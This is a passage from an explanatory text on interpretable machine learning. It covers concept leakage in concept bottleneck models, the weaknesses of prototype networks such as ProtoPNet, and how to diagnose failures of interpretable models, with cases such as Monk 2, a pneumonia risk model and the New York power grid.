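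To simulate a doctor's corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted scores with the radiologists' scores. Replacing two of the ten lowered the typical error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Much larger gains are possible, because *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found that the ten true scores predict the grade with an error of only 0.16. Most of the model's error therefore comes from misreading the signs.

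Replacing the predicted scores with the true ones did not always help. In a joint model with λ set to 0.01, it made the grades slightly worse, which suggests that the predicted scores carried information beyond the concepts they were named after.

### How 0.9 and 0.8 can mean different things

The likely cause is leakage, in which a concept score carries information that the concept's name does not cover. Suppose "bone spur" is the only concept on the list and every patient in a group has one. Half of them also have a narrowed joint, which is not on the list, and only those patients need surgery. A score that reflected only the spur would be close to 1 for everyone, so the second stage could predict who needs surgery no better than chance.

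Suppose the first stage gives 0.9 to patients with a narrowed joint and 0.8 to the others. Both scores count as "spur present" at the usual cutoff of 0.5, so its concept predictions are 100% accurate. But the second stage can learn to recommend surgery for any score above 0.85, which makes its decisions 100% accurate too.

Joint training rewards this arrangement. With the usual logarithmic loss, scores near 1 for everyone give a concept loss of about 0 and a label loss of 0.69 per patient, the same as predicting a 50% chance for each patient. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give an average concept loss of 0.16, and a sharp enough second stage brings the label loss close to 0. If λ is 1, the total loss is about 0.16 for the leaky model and 0.69 for the other. Raising λ to 5 gives the leaky model the higher total loss, but training can lower it again by moving the scores to 0.99 and 0.98, which have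 a concept loss of only 0.015.

A doctor will take a score of 0.8 to mean that a spur is fairly likely, and cannot see that the score also reflects a healthy joint space. If the doctor confirms the spur and correctly raises the score to 1, the model recommends surgery for a patient who doesn't need it.

### The experiments that revealed leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee models that each used just one of the ten concepts. If such a model decided only from that concept, it should do no better than a predictor given the concept's true value. Predictors given the true values had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. Jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of a jointly trained model with all ten concepts. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as the predictors given the true values.

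They also made saliency maps for the bird concepts. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg color missed the leg, even with independent training. They caution that the saliency methods may be at fault.

Sequential training can let extra information through the concepts, even though the first stage never sees the label. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The first stage produces probabilities that vary with where an image lies among the others, and the second stage could use these differences to predict the digit. Even concepts that the researchers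 defined at random, with no meaning, let information through in this way.

Another of their tests left a concept out. The label was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated numbers were positive, but the model had concepts only for the signs of the first two. Those two signs determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise, both labels are equally likely. Predicting from the two signs alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.875, which is exactly what a network trained on the true signs scored. The jointly trained concept model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75.

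Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unnamed score to the model to represent the missing concept. It did not reliably do so, and the named scores still leaked information. Removing correlations between scores, a method called concept whitening, did not help either. Uncorrelated numbers can still share information. For example, if a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its square is uncorrelated with it but depends on it completely.

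### Measuring leakage

Leakage can be invisible in accuracy figures. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two models on artificial images, both with 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the label. When the predicted concepts were replaced with their true values, one model was as accurate as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than that predictor.

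Their main measure, concepts-task leakage (CTL), compares what a score reveals about the label with what the true concept reveals:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the label. In the surgery example, CTL is 1 because the score fully determines the label, while the true concept gives no information about it, since every patient has a spur. A second measure, interconcept leakage, applies the same comparison to pairs of concepts. In eight test settings, CTL's correlation with the accuracy lost when true concepts replaced predicted ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

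Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar measure in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*. They tested it mostly on artificial data, where its stability depended on the classifier they used to estimate it.

A model can have a low CTL score without deciding through its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based variant. The variant scores lower because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

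Parisini and colleagues used their measures to look for causes of leakage. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a weighted sum as the second stage when the true rule was more complicated increased it in 7 of 9. The second result is a problem for designers because a weighted sum is the easiest second stage to read.

### What it costs to stop leakage

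Rounding every score to 0 or 1 turns both 0.9 and 0.8 into 1. Parisini and colleagues regard an independently trained model with rounded scores as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a good deal about an image.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute the extra information in concept scores to the concept loss, which requires a score to contain the concept but does not prevent it from containing anything else. They add a third loss that pulls each score toward one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. If the concept is present in two inputs with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, both scores would move toward the same value.

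To test this, they left some facts that affect the label off the concept list. They then measured how much the scores reduced uncertainty about those facts, beyond what the listed concepts explain. These are the results for a standard model and for their strictest setting:

| Data | Leakage, standard | Leakage, strictest | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
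| Shapes3D (artificial scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two datasets, the remedy removes all the measured leakage, but accuracy falls sharply because the listed concepts carry little information about the label. Almudévar and colleagues do not consider this a fault, since the lost accuracy depended on information outside the list. On the other three datasets, the strictest setting lowers accuracy by 2 to 4 points, and leakage falls by barely more than the margins of error.

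Their method did make corrections more reliable. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error in standard models, while their models kept improving with more corrections. On the animals, where there was little leakage to begin with, corrections worked about equally well with every method.

### Too few concepts or too many

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumor looks. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers. In a leaky model, the score for the tumor's appearance might also contain clues about spread. A model without leakage would have to recommend treatment without taking spread into account.

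When Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts, the accuracy of a second stage trained on true concept values fell from 100% to 84% on both birds and skin lesions. They advise developers to train several classifiers on the true concepts before building anything else. If none is accurate enough and no more concepts are available, they consider the task unsuitable for this kind of model.

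A longer list takes many judgments to label, about 1.3 million for 112 attributes in 11,788 photographs. The bird labels were also so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that, as a result, a bird photographed from behind can still have the label "striped breast". They cut the list to six concepts for the participants in their own study, because earlier work suggested that people find long lists impractical.

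Concept labels may take less work to collect in medicine, where doctors often record the relevant signs anyway. They can also reduce the amount of training data needed. A model that used concepts matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the knee X-rays.

### Concepts from vision-language models

A vision-language model is a network trained on images and text that can judge whether a phrase fits a picture. Developers can use one to label concepts instead of paying experts. They often ask a language model to list useful concepts for each class, then have the vision-language model score every training image for each phrase. An ordinary concept bottleneck model can learn from these scores. (Some developers build concept layers into language models themselves, which raises further problems.)

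*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested three such systems on three datasets. The systems used the experts' own list of concepts, so any disagreement came from the labeling, not the choice of concepts. On some tasks, the systems' labels differed markedly from the experts'. Overall, concept quality was not strongly linked to prediction accuracy, and the systems could still predict the final label correctly from poor concepts. For instance, a model might detect a necktie that isn't there and use it to conclude correctly that a photograph shows a man.

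A developer who checks only final accuracy would therefore miss bad concepts. Finding them requires at least a sample of expert labels, an expense these systems are supposed to avoid.

Automatic concept lists have not solved the problem of missing concepts either. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that models with such lists still tend to be less accurate than black boxes. These models also need concepts that someone can put into words and the vision-language model can recognize, which may rule out specialized fields.

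### Is an imperfect bottleneck still useful?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. The aim should be to confine it, so that one part of the model's representation holds the named concept and changes when a user corrects it, while another part holds whatever the list omits. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage. Training encourages it with an extra loss that measures how well the model predicts the label when every concept is set to its true value.

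The main test used only 22 of the bird concepts. An independently trained model identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A model with the same 22 scores, 500 additional unnamed numbers and the extra loss identified 73.3%, and correcting its concepts made it more accurate. It also seemed to use the concepts sensibly, since an average of 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same as in the independently trained model. The average overlap was 4.5 between two runs of the independent model, and 2.0 when the larger model was trained without the extra loss.

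This refutes the claim that leakage always ruins corrections. But 26 points of accuracy depend on unnamed numbers, which no expert can check. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems wrong about the model's own decision, which the concepts explain completely, although they don't explain why the true label is what it is.

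Correcting a concept can also improve a prediction by giving the model more leaked information, even if the concept itself matters little. Concept embedding models, a popular leaky design, give each concept two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects the list for the true state. Parisini and colleagues found that in bird models the list for the true state contained more information about the species than the other list did.

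The simulated corrections also assume that users never make mistakes. Bogani and colleagues tested 705 members of the public, who judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Some could change the model's six concepts and see its prediction update.

On the sparrows, these people were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they did not. On the emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, the figures were 82% and 83%. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. With them included, accuracy on sparrows was 83%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. That difference could easily be chance. With them excluded, accuracy was 86% and the difference was barely statistically significant, though people who make corrections may be more careful in general.

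Users also changed concepts that were already right. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. At those rates, users correct more concepts than they make wrong only if the model gets more than about 13% of concepts wrong. On the emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, which raises the threshold to about 29%. Users may have made some of these changes to see how they would affect the prediction.

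Experts would presumably make fewer mistakes. But Bogani and colleagues found only one earlier study in which experts corrected the concepts of such a model, and it was in dermatology. That study had no comparison group without corrections, so it cannot show how much the corrections helped.

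## Can an image model explain itself by comparing cases?

Researchers can build image models that decide by comparing parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, usually with a small loss of accuracy. It is less certain what the comparisons mean, because two parts can get a high similarity score without looking alike to a person, and pixels outside the highlighted part can change the score.

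A prototype network needs only the class of each training image, whereas a concept bottleneck model also needs named concepts. It explains a decision with pairs of similar pictures, such as the head of the bird being classified and the head of a clay-colored sparrow. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, which is modeled on how people explain hard cases to each other, as when a radiologist compares a suspected tumor with typical ones.

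### From patches to a score

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on an ordinary image network with its final decision layer removed. The network turns a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches and describes each patch with at least 128 numbers, which are the patch's coordinates in latent space. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, each a point in the same space.

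The model measures the distance d from each prototype to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when d is 0. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match has a similarity of log(1/0.0001), or about 9.2. At a distance of 0.1, the similarity is log(1.01/0.0101) = log 100, or about 4.6. At a distance of 1, it is log(2/1.0001), or about 0.7.

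For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the highest similarity was 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. With the same ε, these similarities correspond to distances of about 0.14 and 0.55.

The model predicts the species with the highest total, which is a weighted sum of these scores. At first, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. The last training step pushes the negative weights toward zero, so a species' total depends mainly on how well the bird matches that species. For a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 and the wing 4.392. With weights of 1, these two matches add 10.9 points to the total. A reader can check this addition as easily as the addition in a scoring system.

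The prototypes start out as arbitrary points. Training penalizes wrong predictions, and it also pulls at least one patch of every training image toward a prototype of its own species and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. At this stage, a prototype is still only a list of numbers. A step called projection then moves each prototype to the position of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so that it corresponds to part of a real photograph.

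Projection could change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the species has a large enough lead over the runner-up. With ten prototypes per species, the required lead is about 14 points, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions.

"This Looks Like That" tested ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared it with the plain version of each. ProtoPNet was 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points more accurate on two of them and 0.3 to 3.5 points less accurate on the other four. The best single ProtoPNet correctly identified 80.2% of the birds, and the best plain network 82.3%. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but gave the reader three times as many prototypes to look at.

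### Similar to the network, different to the eye

A pair of pictures explains a network's decision only if the network matches the same patches a person would. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed with two experiments that a network can match patches that look different to a person and fail to match patches that look alike.

In the first experiment, they took photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to see, changing no pixel value by more than about 3% of its range. They chose the noise so that a prototype would match a different part of the bird. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one, and the match to the stomach scored higher. The model still classified the species correctly.

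They then tried this on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each. They could move at least one of the five matches in 99.5% of the photographs with one underlying network and in 93% with another. Training the models on altered images reduced these rates to 34% and 27%. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second.

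Such faint noise can have a large effect because many tiny changes add up. Suppose one latent coordinate is a sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. Changing every pixel by 0.03 in the right direction shifts the coordinate by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.03 = 0.3. A patch that was 0.1 from a prototype could now be 0.4 away, and its similarity would fall from 4.6 to 2.0. (Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but they are vulnerable in a similar way.)

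Nobody is likely to add such noise to a photograph by accident. The second experiment used JPEG compression, a much more common process that shrinks image files and leaves faint traces. Hoffmann and colleagues strongly compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species and left the others alone. The resulting models identified 80% to 82% of test birds when the test images had the same compression, but only 45% to 50% when no test images were compressed.

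Photographs of half the species had never been compressed, so the errors were probably concentrated in the other half. If the models still recognized 80% of the birds in the unaffected half, they recognized only about 10% to 20% of the rest. They had learned to use the compression traces as a clue to the species. Similarity scores also dropped sharply when the traces were missing, although a photograph looked almost the same with or without them.

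Training rewards the network for placing patches of the same species close together based on any pixel feature that works, such as a wing pattern or a compression artifact. The explanation shows two wings side by side in either case, so it doesn't reveal which feature the network used.

This problem could be reduced with less loss of accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the images during training, regardless of species, so the model could no longer use compression to identify the species. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was 76% to 78%, at most two points lower than with ordinary training. The similarity scores became much steadier, though not completely steady. The remedy works only if the developer knows which irrelevant difference to randomize.

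### Pixels outside the box

ProtoPNet shows where a match is by stretching the 7 by 7 grid of similarities over the photograph and drawing a box around the top 5% of pixels. A user will naturally assume the score came from the pixels in the box.

But the network computes each patch's coordinates in many layers, and most layers mix in information from neighboring positions. If each layer combines a position with the eight around it, ten layers let a patch draw on an area of 21 by 21 positions. The area that can affect a patch is its receptive field. Among the networks that *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) evaluated, the smallest average receptive field was about 70% of the image, while one cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers only 2%. According to *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), ProtoPNet's highlighting method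 ignores the size of the receptive field.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for the problem. The researchers find the prototype with the highest score and draw a box around the part of the image it matches. A program then changes only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, to lower the score as much as possible. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, it would stay the same.

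*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reports results on this test for several models that identify birds. The third column is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one of them.

| Model | Fall in top prototype's score | Change in location | Prototypes of other species that overtake it | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
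| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 21.7% | 1.3 | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| ProtoQuant | 6.8% | 11.7% | 0.3 | 87.9% | 86.2% |

ProtoPNet lost almost a quarter of its top score even though the pixels in the box were unchanged. The program searches for the most damaging changes, so an ordinary change of background would probably lower the score much less. Still, the result shows that the score also depends on pixels outside the box.

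Sacha and colleagues propose a fix. During training, the model processes each image twice, the second time with everything outside the highlighted region blacked out, and is penalized for any difference between the two similarity maps. They also cover random rectangles of the training images with gray or noise. Together, these steps improved the results of all four models they tried, especially ProtoPNet's. The second pass made training about 40% slower.

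ProtoQuant leaves the underlying network unchanged. Ordinary prototype training reshapes the latent space to separate the classes. ProtoQuant only picks out typical points in the latent space of a trained network, then learns how much each point should count for each class. On the birds, it was 87.6% accurate, compared with 88.4% for the plain network. It also works on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and which most earlier prototype networks could not handle well. There it scored 77.9% with one common network, compared with 80.9% for the plain version.

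These scores depend on having many prototypes. When Janusz and colleagues limited the bird model to ten prototypes per species, accuracy fell to 67.2%. Further training brought it back to 86.1%.

### Which feature does a prototype stand for?

Even if a match is in the right place, the user may not know what the two patches have in common. It could be color, shape or texture. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks and found that the main problem is the quality and number of prototypes. Some prototypes show only background, and others are near duplicates. Training the same model again can produce different prototypes. A small set of prototypes is easier to read, but a larger one lets the model learn more meaningful parts.

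Several newer designs try to make each prototype clearer. ProtoConcepts illustrates a prototype with several training patches, so the user can look for what the patches have in common. LucidPPN separates color from shape and texture. PIP-Net lets different classes share prototypes and is trained to assign each patch to just one prototype.

A prototype can still mix two features, such as a bird's head and its wing. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets users split such prototypes in PIP-Net. A user sorts the prototype's best-matching patches into two groups. The program then copies the prototype and trains each copy to respond to a different group, while nearly everything else in the network stays fixed. To save users from searching through hundreds of prototypes, another program first looks for those whose patches form two separate clusters in latent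 space.

A prototype's purity is the share of its best-matching patches that show the same part of the bird. Splitting the ten most mixed prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90, and the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. But on artificial birds, accuracy fell as more prototypes were split.

They also tested the method on 54 people, 18 for each of three sets of images. Users agreed that most of the selected prototypes were mixed (92% for birds, 86% for cars and 71% for pets). After the split, they rated 80% to 88% of the prototypes as more consistent, though they may have been generous because they were judging splits they had just made. On the pets, two users agreed on how to sort a patch only half the time, perhaps because some of those prototypes mixed more than two features.

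Purity figures from different studies are hard to compare. PIP-Net's original purity, above 0.9, came from a grid of 28 by 28 patches. Janusz and colleagues tested a version with the usual 7 by 7 grid and most of the network fixed, and its purity was about 0.35.

### A test with 120 people

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can recognize what a prototype stands for. Its model, also called DisParQ, assigns every location in an image to exactly one of 1,024 learned parts and uses at most 16 parts per image. A separate code records how each part looks in that image, such as the type of wheel. The model learns the parts and codes from an already trained image network, without class labels or words.

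A user study with 120 members of the public compared DisParQ with PIP-Net and with CFM, a model that describes its parts in words. Each person answered 42 questions about birds, cars and a more varied set of objects, without knowing which model a question came from. In half of the questions, people saw image patches for one prototype and rated how consistently the patches showed the same feature. In the other half, they saw such patches next to a new image with four marked regions and chose which region the model had matched to the prototype, or "none of the above".

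| Correct region chosen | DisParQ | PIP-Net | CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Cars | 72.9% | 63.6% | 56.7% |
| Varied objects | 69.3% | 53.2% | 48.6% |
| All | 69.0% | 60.1% | 51.5% |

Random guessing among the four regions would be right 25% of the time, so people learned something from the patches of all three models. People did significantly better with DisParQ than with the others overall, although its lead over PIP-Net on the birds could be due to chance. They also rated its parts as the most consistent overall. On the varied objects, they gave all three models similarly low ratings, even though they chose the right region far more often with DisParQ. A prototype can apparently look inconsistent to people and still help them predict where the model will find it.

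People still chose the wrong answer to almost a third of the questions about DisParQ. The study also did not test whether they could predict the model's final answer or notice when it was wrong.

DisParQ loses very little accuracy. On ImageNet, it scored 83.2%, compared with 83.4% for the network it was built on. But it gives up the part of ProtoPNet that is easiest to follow. ProtoPNet adds up its similarity scores with visible weights, while DisParQ combines its parts with another small neural network. To find out how much a part mattered, Pardyl and colleagues remove it and measure how far the score of the predicted class falls. That is a post hoc explanation, though one in terms of parts that people can recognize fairly well. (Whether even ProtoPNet's visible sum counts as its actual reasoning is a separate dispute.)

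### What medical images require

Most of this evidence comes from images of birds and cars, where anyone can see when a model has wrongly matched a head to a stomach. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that a bad match is much harder to notice in a medical image. Suppose one clinic treats most of the cancer patients and also compresses its X-rays more strongly than other clinics do. A model could match a new X-ray to a stored cancer case because of the compression, but the explanation would show two similar-looking pieces of tissue.

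Image size is another obstacle. Most prototype networks start from a network trained on images of 224 by 224, or about 50,000, pixels. Elhadri and colleagues point out that mammograms have millions of pixels, and scans of whole tissue slides can have billions. Shrinking a ten-million-pixel mammogram to 224 by 224 leaves one pixel for every 200, which could erase a small sign of disease.

Medical signs also vary in size, so a fixed-size patch may cut one off or include too much around it. XProtoNet, a model for chest X-rays, therefore learns how large an area each prototype should cover.

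Prototype networks often miss the relevant region in medical images altogether, and many of their prototypes are irrelevant to the diagnosis. IAIA-BL, a prototype network for masses in mammograms, addresses this by using labels for individual pixels. According to Michalski and colleagues, its training penalizes prototypes that respond to irrelevant areas, but the method takes a lot of labor. It also gives up much of the advantage that prototype networks have over concept bottleneck models, since class labels alone are no longer enough.

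Prototypes can be medically meaningful without such labels. Elhadri and colleagues show that a PIP-Net model for fractures learned a prototype matching one type in the Weber system, which doctors use to classify ankle fractures. Another prototype, for images without a fracture, covered a place where fractures are common.

PIP-Net also exposed a shortcut in photographs of skin lesions. Some photographs showed colored patches next to the lesion, but only when the lesion was benign. The model learned a prototype for the patches and used it as evidence that a lesion was benign. Anyone who looked at the prototype could see the mistake, and a developer might then remove it. The compression traces in the bird photographs were a similar shortcut, but the prototypes did not reveal them because people could not see them.

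Doctors are the right people to judge whether such prototypes make medical sense, but Elhadri and colleagues found that researchers rarely ask experts in the field to evaluate them, because it takes too much time and money. Many of the 53 papers propose ways to improve the prototypes or the training. One method, ProtoPDebug, uses feedback from users to keep a model from learning the same shortcut again. But misleading feedback can make the model worse, and users still lack a convenient way to inspect the model's predictions.

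## When an interpretable model does badly, how does one find the cause?

An interpretable model can do badly because the data are wrong, a feature is missing, the constraints are too tight, the search stopped too soon, or the training objective rewards the wrong thing. Running an exact optimizer can show whether the problem is a poor search or constraints that are too tight. Faulty data or a wrong objective is often found only when someone who knows the field reads the model. But a reader can also draw the wrong conclusion, because models that predict equally well can give the same feature very different effects.

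Rudin and colleagues observe that "understandable models have understandable flaws," so users are rarely satisfied with the first model an algorithm produces. A black box may have the same flaws without anyone noticing, so complaints about an interpretable model don't show that it is worse.

An analyst can start by splitting the model's error into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{(\text{error} - \text{best allowed})}_{\text{search}} + \underbrace{(\text{best allowed} - \text{best possible})}_{\text{constraints}} + \underbrace{\text{best possible}}_{\text{noise, missing features}}$$

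"Best allowed" is the lowest error of any model that meets the constraints, and "best possible" is the lowest error of any model that uses the same columns. The errors of black-box models give a rough estimate of the best possible error. If several of them do as badly as a small tree, the outcome is probably noisy or the table lacks an important column. Only new information can show which, since an outcome that looks random given age and blood pressure might be predictable from a scan.

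Wrong records can increase any of the three parts, but a wrong objective may increase none of them, because the error then measures the wrong thing.

### Poor search or tight constraints?

Suppose a greedy algorithm returns a tree with 8 leaves that gets 30% of the training cases wrong, while a black box gets 22% wrong. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the tree's error plus penalty is 0.38. The greedy algorithm doesn't give a limit on how good a tree could be, so the eight-point gap in error might come from the algorithm's choices or from the tree's small size.

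An exact optimizer also keeps a lower bound, a total that it has proved no allowed tree can beat. There are three possible results:

- The search finishes with a tree that has 6 leaves and 23% errors, for a total of 0.29. The greedy search was at fault.
- The optimizer proves that no tree has a total below 0.37. Better searching could then lower the total by at most 0.01, so the constraints are the problem. A tree that matched the black box's 22% would need at least 15 leaves, and the analyst can decide whether that is still readable.
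- Time runs out with a lower bound of 0.25. The best total is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.38, and the cause is still unknown.

The bound applies only to the training cases, the chosen penalty and the thresholds the optimizer was allowed to use, so a tree that is optimal in this sense can still overfit.

### Monk 2

Monk 2 is an artificial test problem with six features. The correct answer is "yes" when exactly two of the six have their first possible value. There are 432 possible cases, of which 169 are for training, and the test uses all 432. Rudin and colleagues compare a tree from CART, the greedy algorithm, with an optimal one from GOSDT:

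| Algorithm | Leaves | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 16 | 75.74% | 69.44% |
| GOSDT | 9 | 81.07% | 73.15% |

GOSDT's tree has fewer leaves and makes fewer training errors than CART's, so its total of training error plus leaf penalty is lower whatever the size of that penalty. At 0.01 per leaf, the totals are 0.403 for CART and 0.279 for GOSDT. CART's search was therefore at least part of its problem.

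Someone who had run only CART might have concluded that decision trees don't suit this problem. Rudin thinks Breiman made this mistake when he gave trees a B for prediction. CART does not optimize any overall objective, so a good tree may exist even if CART doesn't find one.

But the better search didn't help much. Always answering "no" would be right in 290 of the 432 cases. CART's tree is right in 300 and GOSDT's in 316, which leaves 116 errors. GOSDT's tree is already optimal on the training cases, so searching longer can't improve it there. Noise can't explain the errors either, because the features determine the answer.

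The remaining causes are the constraints, the columns and the small training set. Applying the rule exactly requires counting the features at their first value, which takes a tree 41 leaves, and 169 cases are few for learning that many. An extra column with this count would reduce the tree to three leaves (fewer than two, exactly two, more than two). Either allowing more leaves or adding the column would make an exact tree possible, but only the column would keep the tree readable, and somebody has to think of adding it.

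### When accuracy rewards the fault

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowered the risk, the pattern Lipton later described. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying.

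The neural network had surely learned the same pattern, and the team knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received extra care, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight for asthma.

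Two decades later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a GAM on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model used 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

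*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that nobody noticed this in the 1990s because the old rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The neural network had probably learned those patterns too. A readable model can therefore expose a fault in the data only if the fault affects something the model contains, and a very short list of rules leaves most things out.

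Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know who will die given the usual care, while a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know who would die without it. The data contain hardly any untreated asthma patients.

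A test on held-back patients can't detect this problem, because those patients received the same care as the patients in the training data. Learning that asthma lowers risk improves the model's test score, so correcting the model would normally lower it.

The GAM also exposed a fault in the records. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, with high risk at very low and very high rates and no change between 40 and 120 beats a minute. Caruana and colleagues checked and found no patients with a recorded rate in that range. The database listed 91% of patients with a heart rate of 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or it was assumed to be normal. If another hospital entered a true rate of 75, the model would use a part of the curve that was fitted without data.

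### Repairing the records of a power grid

Rudin's work on manhole fires in New York City was part of a project that Columbia University and the power company Con Edison began in 2004. In *Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid*, Rudin, Waltz and colleagues describe having to work out which of the dispatchers' trouble tickets reported serious events and which reported possible warning signs, such as flickering lights.

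Rudin reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed version of the data. The significant gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing the data, which corrected errors and revealed false assumptions about how the data was generated. In the end, the most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful features that the team had developed over several rounds.

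*Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes one tool for finding the cause. The researchers' model ranked tens of thousands of manholes in Manhattan by their risk of a serious event, and the tool produced a profile of each one. The profiles helped the researchers remove outliers and features that only seemed predictive. A count of past tickets could be such a feature if it included tickets that dispatchers wrote after a fire had started.

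The project is good evidence that repairing data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. It is weaker evidence that the model has to be interpretable, because engineers could also have studied profiles of the manholes that a black box ranked highest. But it would have been harder for them to find out which feature caused a manhole's high ranking.

### Two columns with the same information

In the examples so far, people correctly spotted a problem by reading the model. But a GAM's curves can mislead them when two features overlap.

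Take the extreme case of a table that contains the same measurement twice, perhaps once in kilograms and once in pounds. After conversion to the same unit, both columns have the value x for every patient. For any curve u,

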